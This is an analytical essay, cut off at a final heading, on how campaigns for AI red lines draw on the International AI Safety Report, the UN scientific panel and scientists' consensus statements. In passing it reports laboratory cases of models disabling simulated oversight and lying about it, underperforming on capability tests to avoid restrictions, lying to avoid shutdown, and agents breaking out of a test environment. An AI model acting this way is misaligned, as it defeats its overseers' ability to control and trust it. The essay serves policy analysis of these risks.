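# How campaigns for AI red lines use expert assessments

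## What counts as expert assessment, and why do campaigners need it?

An AI red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that its supporters judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This definition comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal to governments managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Campaigners want governments to agree on such prohibitions internationally, as governments did for biological and chemical weapons. To make their case, campaigners rely on documents in which experts review the evidence about AI or endorse a judgement of it.

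Some red lines concern what people do with AI, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what an AI system itself can do, such as copying itself or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. Both examples come from the organisers of the Global Call, who offer them only as illustrations. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

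The phrase "under any circumstances" allows no exceptions, but the evidence of danger usually comes with qualifications. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; "the Safety Report" for short) is part of a series that governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It notes that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That wording is consistent with the models giving no real help at all. A campaigner who wants an absolute ban on AI systems that help people build such weapons therefore has to rely partly on a failure to rule out the danger.

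Some red lines depend on experts more than others. People don't need a forecast of AI capabilities to object to AI-generated sexual abuse material of children, because the objection is moral and most people already share it. But to assess a ban on self-copying systems, a minister or a voter needs help judging whether any system can copy itself, or soon will be able to, and whether a test would catch it. The distinction isn't perfectly clean. The Global Call's organisers list mass persuasion among the uses of AI they want banned, but their ban would apply only to systems whose persuasive ability "demonstrably" exceeds that of human experts, and somebody would have to measure that. Campaigners therefore need experts most for harms that have not happened yet, although experts have the least evidence about those harms.

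### Three kinds of document

Strictly speaking, an expert assessment is a structured review of the published evidence that appointed experts write to inform governments. Campaigners also cite consensus statements, which are short texts that experts sign to endorse a judgement or demand, and commissioned reviews, which one government or public body orders from experts it chooses.

| | International assessment | Consensus statement | Commissioned review |
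|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it? | Several governments together, or the UN | Often nobody; the organisers of a meeting or campaign start it | One government or public body |
| Who writes it? | Appointed experts, with outside reviewers | A few drafters, whose text others then sign | Experts whom that body selects |
| Does it review the evidence? | Yes, this is its main task | Not necessarily | Usually |
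| Does it recommend policy? | No | Often | Often |

The Safety Report shows how much work goes into an international assessment. More than 30 people drafted it under its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Subject specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so companies whose products were being assessed could object. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

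In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence ("the UN panel"). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must give the UN one summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes.

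Signing a consensus statement takes relatively little effort. The Global Call's organisers cite the 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. Its signatories called for several red lines, including one on self-copying. The organisers list the statement under "Scientific Consensus", next to a set of 2018 guidelines that hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society groups supported.

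In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) defined scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He distinguished producing evidence from synthesizing it, and both from forming a consensus. In his view, the Safety Report is the best synthesis available for AI policy and can record existing agreement, but he thought there was no real mechanism for bringing AI researchers to agreement. Bommasani was arguing that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, should take on that job, and he wrote before the UN panel existed, but his distinction still holds. A list of signatures shows that the signatories agree with each other, but not what researchers who declined or were never asked would have said.

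### Facts, testimony and the demand for experts

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of cross-border campaigns by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, gives an influential explanation of why campaigners need information as well as moral arguments. Campaigners rarely command votes, money or troops on the scale that governments do, but they can find credible information quickly, put it in a politically usable form, and get it to people who can act on it. Keck and Sikkink called this information politics. They also included information in their definition of an advocacy network, whose members are held together by shared values, a common way of talking and a dense exchange of information (Carnegie 2000, a record of a lecture by Sikkink).

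Keck and Sikkink added that facts alone seldom move anyone. Campaigns pair them with testimony from people whose lives the problem has touched, and frame both in simple terms of right and wrong. For AI, such testimony exists for only some of the harms. Families of children harmed with generated images can speak about it, but no one can yet testify to an epidemic that an AI system helped to start. The Global Call's page features personal statements by prominent signatories, including Bengio and a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, where a human rights campaign might feature survivors. Experts are therefore supplying the testimony as well as the facts, which leaves little else to persuade a listener who doubts them.

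Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, looked at the same exchange from the governments' side. He pointed out that officials who don't understand the technical aspects of a problem will struggle to work out their own country's interest in it. They turn for help to what he called an epistemic community, which is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share certain values and agree about what causes the problem and how to test a claim. They also work on a common practical project, presumably because they believe it will make people better off.

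Uncertainty creates a demand for interpretation. Haas meant by this an account of how some physical or social process works and what would probably follow from acting on it, rather than raw data or guesses about what other states intend. Officials come to rely on the experts who provide this account and delegate work to them. The experts' picture of the problem shapes what the government sees as its interests, and that government may in turn persuade other governments. In the same issue's studies of whaling and the ozone layer, the experts also identified specific policies for governments to adopt.

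If Haas is right, hedged findings are less embarrassing for campaigners than they look, because governments consult experts when they are uncertain. But he also said that the distribution of power between states still decides how far any government follows expert advice. One study in the issue, of economists after the Second World War, suggested that expert agreement was possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl". Advanced AI doesn't look like such an area, because the United States and China openly compete over it.

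It is also doubtful that the people behind the Safety Report form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell all worked on the report and signed the Global Call. But the report's team also included two researchers known for a much less dramatic view of the technology. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and together they have argued that AI is best understood as a "normal technology". A team that includes both camps can agree on what the published studies found, but that does not mean its members agree on what causes the danger, let alone share a project. The Global Call's signatories come closer to Haas's definition because they at least share a project.

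A community of this kind does not have to consist of scientists either. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most research on epistemic communities had focused too narrowly on groups of scientists. The Global Call's organisers seem to take a similar view. They want diplomats and specialists in the affected fields to help draft red lines, and they point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has begun to list ways AI could assist chemical weapons work.

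### What makes an assessment influential

Many careful assessments change nothing. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why, using cases from US water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It concludes that information must be salient, credible and legitimate for decision makers to use it.

Information is salient when it is relevant to a choice that somebody faces. An accurate forecast of total rainfall may be no use to farmers, for example, because they also need to know when the rain will come. Information is credible when its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate when the audience regards the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to the interests and concerns of different parties.

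All three qualities depend on who is judging. A finding may be credible to a computer scientist in Montreal but illegitimate to a ministry that had no part in producing it. Strength in two of the qualities doesn't make up for a serious lack of the third. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because they had little interest in the questions it addressed. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their own scientists were taking part. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a shorter version of the argument by the same team, stressed that institutions do best when they raise the three qualities together.

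Cash and colleagues argued that most people can't judge technical claims for themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisations stood behind the work and whether the process let "interests" in. This is presumably why the Global Call's organisers put the number of Nobel and Turing laureates among their signatories (15) near the top of the page. Cash and colleagues also noted that people who dislike an assessment's implications emphasise its uncertainties and disagreements to attack its credibility. This complicates Haas's claim that uncertainty sends governments to experts, because the same uncertainty gives opponents a way to discredit those experts. Both effects can occur, and which is stronger in a given dispute is an empirical question.

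Raising one of the qualities can lower another, as the UN panel shows. Few bodies can claim more legitimacy, since the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, appoints the panel's members, and the rules require a balance of regions and of men and women. But the General Assembly also confined the panel's work to the non-military domain. The resolution gives no reason, but states that are building weapons would probably not have supported a panel with a mandate to examine them. Two of the Global Call's examples of red lines, lethal autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons, therefore fall outside what the panel may study, so the most broadly based scientific body on AI has almost no salience for campaigners who care about those two.

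This framework comes from case studies in environmental and agricultural policy and was not designed to predict whether states will accept a ban. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*, reexamined it in light of "post-truth" politics and claimed only tentative support for its usefulness there. It is more useful for identifying ways an assessment could fail than for working out how to make one influential.

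### "Policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive"

International assessments follow a rule familiar from the IPCC's work on climate, that they should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Experts may describe a risk and the probable effects of various measures against it, but they may not tell governments which measure to take. The UN General Assembly wrote this rule into the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in almost the same words, and the panel's task is accordingly to record where scientists agree and disagree. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they state that neither their report nor its expert advisory panel endorses any particular regulatory approach.

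This leaves a gap in the campaigner's argument. In the biological weapons case, tests could not rule out that a model would give meaningful help. To conclude that nobody may deploy such a system, the campaigner has to add that even a possible contribution to a biological weapon is intolerable, whatever else the model is good for. That is a value judgement, which no test result can establish. The campaigner must also argue that a ban would work better than milder measures, and that inspectors could tell which systems had crossed the line. Those claims need evidence about bans and inspections, which tests of a model's biological knowledge don't provide. The companies that ran the tests responded to the same results by adding safeguards and releasing the models, and the finding by itself doesn't show that they were wrong.

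The rule still helps campaigners. A finding from people who aren't asking for anything is harder to dismiss as lobbying, and governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common description of the risks. But the rule also means that campaigners can't honestly claim that an assessment supports a prohibition, only that it supports one premise of their argument. They have to defend the other premises themselves or find somebody with the standing to do so.

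Sometimes a politician or an official responds to an expert assessment by calling for action. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The urgency was his own, since the panel's mandate doesn't let it issue such instructions. He asked for prompt action and shared rules, but not for a ban.

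As a next step, the Global Call's organisers propose that the UN panel write a thematic brief setting out a scientific consensus on "technically clear and verifiable red lines". The panel is free to write thematic briefs, and its rule against prescribing policy would probably allow it to explain which prohibitions an inspector could check and which are too vague to test. It would break that rule if it named the prohibitions that governments should adopt.

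## What do the two international AI assessments find, and how firmly?

The Safety Report of February 2026 and the UN panel's first report, published five months later, describe much the same situation. AI systems are improving quickly, tests before release are a poor guide to how those systems will behave afterwards, and AI companies hold most of the relevant information. The reports differ more in how firmly they state their findings on the worst dangers. The UN report is often blunter, even though it had to satisfy forty people.

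### How the Safety Report is made

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An interim report followed in 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues issued two short updates later that year and then the second edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

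Experts nominated by governments sit on an advisory panel that gives only technical feedback. The writers use that feedback "where appropriate", and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, so no government can veto a finding. The nominating countries include China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs, provide the secretariat.

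This arrangement lets the writers keep a sentence that some of the nominees dislike, but it also makes it hard to tell who endorses that sentence. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. A campaigner who writes that "100 experts" reached some conclusion is therefore overstating the support for it. Most of the hundred only advised the writers, although the report's introduction loosely counts everyone as part of the writing team.

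The scope has also narrowed. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026 the team focused on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI systems can do, partly because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and partly to leave the broader issues to the UN panel. The team kept some well-documented harms, such as scams and fake intimate images, but dropped several other topics on which people can already observe the harm, and kept the ones where the science is least developed. The 2026 edition therefore probably has a larger share of hedged claims, however much researchers learned in between. Those hedges don't show that experts are becoming less sure about AI in general.

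### How the UN panel wrote its report

The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They first met in March, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. According to the UN's page for the report, its central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the writing took "about a month and a half". The quotation comes from the UN's automatic transcript, which is not an official record.

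The members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". Like the Safety Report's writers, they had full discretion over the content. Unlike those writers, they say that wider consultation with outside experts is still to come. That is understandable given the deadline, but it means the UN text had been checked less than the Safety Report when it appeared.

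The two reports are also less independent of each other than their separate origins suggest. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel that produced the other report. Two computer scientists, Teresa Ludermir from Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf from Germany, were senior advisers to the Safety Report and are members of the panel. The panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma and on how assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. When campaigners cite both reports for the same finding, adding the panel's report gives the finding more political weight because the panel's members come from so many countries, but it provides less scientific confirmation than a second team starting from scratch would have.

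### Three dangers, side by side

Both reports hedge their findings for several reasons, and the reason affects how the uncertainty could be reduced. If data are missing, a good study could supply them. If a result comes only from a laboratory, researchers still have to find out whether it holds in ordinary use. If experts disagree about the same results, another study might not settle much. Some claims are also about systems that nobody has built yet.

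| Danger | What limits the claim | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Laboratory-only evidence | "Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings" | "In laboratory settings, AI systems have been shown to violate their safety instructions" |
| Loss of control | Disagreement among experts | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" | No such statement |
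| Loss of control | Unknown future | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but are improving | The risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency |
| Biological weapons | Missing data | "substantial uncertainty remains about how these capabilities affect risk in practice" | The extent of the risk and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood" |
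| Biological weapons | Disagreement among experts | Researchers debate whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise | No such statement |
| Cyberattack | Missing data | The effect on scale and severity "remains uncertain because establishing causal effects is difficult" | No such statement |
| Cyberattack | Laboratory-only evidence | Capabilities have improved, "at least in research settings" | No such limit: a model found unknown flaws in widely used software |
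| Cyberattack | Unknown future | "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain" | The balance will depend partly on how far defenders adopt AI |

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Current systems are not capable enough. They lose track of long tasks and cannot reliably complete key steps of copying themselves. Self-copying is one of the behaviours that the Global Call's organisers suggest banning.

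The worrying results come mostly from experiments. In one, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so without instructions that encourage it. Reported expert opinion on the overall danger is divided. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

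The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves out the Safety Report's reassurance about current systems and its account of the disagreement about likelihood. The panel writes that the danger grows as AI agents gain autonomy and that present oversight cannot adequately manage it. It doesn't define loss of control, which may explain part of the difference. Its phrase "losing control of one or more AI agents" could cover an agent that ignores an instruction until somebody switches it off, which would not count as loss of control under the Safety Report's definition.

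The UN text also includes the laboratory qualification in the executive summary but not throughout. In the chapter on testing, the panel describes deception as "increasingly observed in practice" and mentions models lying and cheating to avoid shutdown, without referring to experiments. A campaigner could quote either passage accurately, but the two would leave readers with quite different impressions.

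**Biological weapons.** The two reports are closest on this risk, since both teams say that the crucial data are missing. Bengio and colleagues explain that the direct test would compare how far novices get towards a weapon with an AI system and with only an internet connection. Running or publishing such a study could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The existing treaties therefore make it harder to measure the danger that a further ban would address.

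One recent study of this kind found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier studies found no effect or small effects that were generally not statistically significant, but they used older models and few, possibly unrepresentative, participants. In a different test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. That result is evidence about knowledge, but an attacker would also need equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. Experts disagree about how much protection those barriers still provide.

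The UN panel gives the topic one entry in a list of evidence gaps. The panel writes that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered organisms, but that the real extent of the risk is poorly understood. The entry cites none of these studies and covers only non-state actors. The panel interprets its non-military mandate as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain.

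The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues write that there is strong evidence of criminals and state-backed groups using AI in their operations, and they cite one developer's report of an attacker who automated 80–90% of an intrusion. They can't establish how much difference this has made. AI may have increased the number of attacks, or defenders may have become better at noticing them. Their wording isn't quite consistent. They call the effect on the scale of attacks "uncertain" in the key points, but write a few pages later that AI "is contributing" to observed increases in speed and scale.

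They also found no reports of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help, though this finding covers only evidence published before December 2025. Test performance was uneven. One system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but failed every challenge in a professional one.

By July the UN panel had newer material, and a box in its report describes Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within weeks. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The panel relies here on the companies' own accounts, from Anthropic and from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, although bugs that have been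 found and fixed are hard to dispute. It remains uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because both can use the same search for flaws.

### How likely is "likely"?

The UN panel doesn't use a fixed scale of likelihood or confidence. It says the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but readers can't tell whether "may" means one chance in a hundred or one in two. The IPCC, by contrast, ties words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability.

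Bengio and colleagues come closer to a scale of likelihood in a table on cyberattacks. They judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because AI can clearly do this work and several sources report multiple actors using it for that purpose. They say "likely" for political influence operations, and for data theft they think AI's contribution was probably secondary to other causes. The table doesn't define these terms as probabilities, but it gives a reason for each judgement that readers can check.

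The percentages come from other researchers' surveys of forecasters. In one pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would speed up enough in the next few years to fit six years' worth into two, while forecasters with a good general record gave 8%. The Safety Report describes the spread of opinion on loss of control in words. It calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", which is candid but gives campaigners no figure to quote.

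### What they say about prohibitions and thresholds

The phrase "red line" does not appear in the UN panel's report. The nearest thing in either document is the risk threshold, a level of capability at which a developer has promised to do something. Bengio and colleagues describe three sets of these in their chapter on biological risk:

- OpenAI rates a model as "High capability" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It activated the matching safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, for lack of definitive evidence either way.
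- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added mitigations.

All three companies added protection and released the model, whereas a red line would forbid the system. These passages therefore support campaigners' claim that companies recognise dangerous levels of capability, but not the claim that companies have agreed to stop there. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praises "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments, but this is his opinion and not one of the report's findings.

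Where the Safety Report does discuss restrictions, it tends to point out a drawback. It warns that overly broad limits on AI's use in cybersecurity could slow defenders down and weaken national security. With specialised biological tools, policymakers face what it calls a difficult choice between restricting them and actively supporting their development for good uses. These passages don't rule out a narrow prohibition, but opponents of a broad one could quote them.

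The UN panel's main passage on thresholds is more useful to campaigners. By mid-2026 leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded their internal thresholds. They set those thresholds themselves, and nobody outside the companies applies a standard test or verifies the result. At the launch Ressa called this an accountability gap. The gap is an argument for outside verification, but campaigners would still have to make the case for a ban.

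Two other passages in the UN report bear on prohibition more directly. In one, the panel opposes barring minors from all generative AI, writing that this would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would do nothing to protect adults. In the other, at the end of the section on AI agents, the panel says that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This passage states the purpose of some liability and reporting rules, though it sounds like a red line when taken alone. It doesn't say which systems have that potential, and read strictly, it would rule out a good deal of existing technology.

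Both passages seem to conflict with the rule against prescribing policy, as does the panel's statement that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. When a reporter asked at the launch why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, Bengio answered that making recommendations was not its role. The panel evidently does recommend some things, so the rule can't fully explain why red lines are missing. The members may have disagreed about them, or may not have got to the subject in six weeks.

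### Two versions of the evidence dilemma

Both teams use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the position of governments that must make rules about AI before the research is done. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, acting too early can entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits the idea to the Safety Report but changes the emphasis. The panel says in its executive summary that governments need evidence to decide well, but that it might be too late by the time the evidence exists. In a later chapter, it adds that deciding now means deciding without enough scientific grounding. It doesn't mention in either passage that an early rule might be harmful or hard to undo. Elsewhere, when explaining why governing AI under uncertainty is different, the panel does say that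 mistakes with AI are not always reversible.

The shift is small, but campaigners for a prohibition have good reason to prefer the UN version. If the only danger is acting too late, more uncertainty is more reason to hurry. If bad rules can also become entrenched, someone has to show that a ban would still look sensible after a few more years of research, which is harder to show for an absolute ban than for a measure with a review date. At the launch, Ressa was more even-handed than the panel's text, saying that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

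The dilemma also varies by danger. Fake sexual images and AI-assisted fraud already harm people, and governments can count the victims, though incompletely. But conclusive evidence about loss of control might not come until it happens.

### "The floor of our concern"

Ressa, who like Bengio has signed the Global Call, told reporters at the launch that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations transcript, she explained that forty scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The findings that remain are the minimum that all of them accept, and she considers that minimum alarming enough.

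This claim is useful to campaigners because it lets them cite a cautious report as evidence that the experts are privately more worried. It is plausible, but only to a point. The Safety Report records that some experts take the risk of human extinction seriously, while the UN report does not mention extinction. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, so it could have reported concern about extinction as a minority view, but it used the milder phrase "catastrophic outcomes".

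But negotiation can remove reassuring statements as well as alarming ones, because members who think AI is dangerous can object to wording just as sceptical members can. The UN report's discussion of loss of control fits this pattern, since it leaves out both the reassurance about current systems and the sceptical experts.

The panel's forecasts are also bolder. It writes that the field is advancing towards agentic networks "and, ultimately, self-improving systems", while the Safety Report describes everything from stagnation to rapid acceleration by 2030 as plausible and reports little consensus on which is most likely. At the launch, Bengio sounded closer to the Safety Report. He said that some researchers expect a plateau, that he saw no evidence for one, and that companies' progress could still stall the following month.

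Seeking consensus does not have to produce understatement. Whether it does depends on who takes part, which claims they object to, and whether they cut disputed points or report the dispute. The six-week drafting period probably encouraged them to cut disputed points.

Ressa also claims more agreement than the panel does. She called the report the minimum that "we all agree on", but under the disclaimer, members don't have to endorse every point. Even if all forty had endorsed every sentence, that would put a lower limit on how worried they are, not on how dangerous AI is, because they could all be overestimating the danger.

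The panel makes a better argument for treating parts of the report as a floor, though in a much narrower context. On a test of AI research engineering, AI agents had beaten human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but had done less well at eight hours. The panel notes that systems had improved since those results appeared, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling, for performance". This argument relies on the fact that old measurements of a rising quantity will usually be too low, not on a theory about how committees behave. It applies to capabilities but not automatically to harm, because defences and safeguards may also be improving.

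### How fast the findings date

In the Safety Report's best-known finding on autonomy, for example, Bengio and colleagues say that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. "Reliably" meant an 80% success rate. Elsewhere, the report gives 25 minutes at 80% and just over two hours at 50%. All of these figures are based on the time-horizon method of METR, a research organisation, which ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert.

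One assessment gave a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks AI can complete. The UN panel's report reproduced a chart on which the doubling time since October 2024 was 4.6 months. Starting from half an hour at the end of November 2025, the slower rate would give about an hour by the time the UN report came out. The faster rate would give nearly an hour and a half, assuming it also holds at 80% reliability. These figures are extrapolations, not measurements, and individual models can be well above the trend. Even so, anyone who quoted "half an hour" as the current state of AI in July 2026 was probably too low by a factor of two or more.

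Forecasts went out of date even faster. For the Safety Report, experts estimated an even chance that AI would solve 75% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the best score at 88% in 2026, up from 19% in January 2025. The forecast and the Panel's figure may not cover exactly the same set of problems, but AI seems to have passed 75% within months of the Safety Report's publication. On CyberGym, which asks AI agents to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% in mid-2025 to 83.1% a year later.

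The most reassuring phrases in the Safety Report, such as "cannot yet" and "current systems lack", are also likely to go out of date soonest, because a single new model can make them false. Hedges about missing data last much longer, since releasing better models doesn't reveal how many extra cyberattacks AI has caused or how much help a novice would get with a pathogen. If anything, better models make the second question harder to answer, because any study of an older model loses its relevance while the researchers are still writing it up.

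Both assessments also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is less reassuring than it used to be. Neither assessment treats this problem as solved.

The UN panel's numbers run only to May 2026. On the day of the launch, Ressa said that already felt like "a while ago." Thematic briefs may fill some of the gap before the panel's next annual report, which is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027. If task lengths keep doubling every 4.6 months, by then they will be about six times what they were in May 2026.

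## What do scientists' consensus statements add?

A consensus statement can demand a ban, which the Safety Report and the UN panel are not supposed to do. The signatories only need wording that enough of their colleagues will accept, and what they can ask for depends a good deal on whose signatures they want.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in mid-2023, is a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. The centre, an American non-profit, explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and that a short text might help. AI researchers and public figures signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that leaders of the companies building the technology also signed,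 including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

The statement contains no probability, no explanation of how extinction would happen and no policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%, and "priority" could mean a research grant or a treaty. This is presumably why company leaders could sign it and continue developing AI. A campaigner can fairly use the statement to answer anyone who says that only outsiders worry about AI, but not to claim that the signatories want anything prohibited.

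### Five red lines from Beijing

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) were much more specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help, which also covers building new systems that are at least as capable;
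- act to increase its own power and influence "unduly";
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The small, eminent group included the Turing Award winners Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, and governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they agreed the text after one day of discussion, though somebody had probably drafted it beforehand. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". The list reached a government within two days, but nobody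 outside the room had reviewed it.

Three of the five lines forbid an ability, so a developer would cross them by building the system, even if nobody misused it. The line on power forbids only actions. Several lines also depend on words that somebody would have to turn into a number, such as "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". For example, NDTV reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment in 2026 and attacked another AI company. Whether those agents crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts as serious, and the statement gives no figure.

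The statement's burden of proof is probably its most important part. The signatories want developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a red line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The companies in the Safety Report's biological weapons case released their models with extra safeguards. Under the Beijing rule, however, a company that can't rule out substantial help has not met the burden of proof, so the most common hedge in the assessments becomes a reason to withhold permission. The rule would be hard to satisfy with tests alone, because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. The signatories also don't specify who decides whether a demonstration is convincing.

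They also ask governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They want developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The statement gives no evidence that a third is the right share, though a consensus statement doesn't need to include any.

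### Agreement on research in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research and does not prohibit anything. The first version came out of a conference that Singapore organised in April 2025, and it sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. After a second conference, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which adds preparing society for failures and misuse as a fourth area. They describe the text as "not a policy document".

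More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the update. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, officials from several governments' AI safety institutes, and a member of the campaign group ControlAI. Such a varied group could probably agree because the text requires so little of any of them. According to the update, competitors lose little or nothing by sharing safety research.

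The contributors list "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" among the remaining research priorities on loss of control, which is still awkward for campaigners. Bengio, Yao and Xue all sat on the steering committee, two years after they had helped draw up five red lines in Beijing. Campaigners can correctly reply that company researchers now accept that red lines are worth defining, but neither text contains a definition that diplomats could put straight into a treaty.

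The more recent *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) falls somewhere between the Singapore and Beijing statements. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the world to be able to slow down, but they don't say that it should.

### A ban until scientists agree

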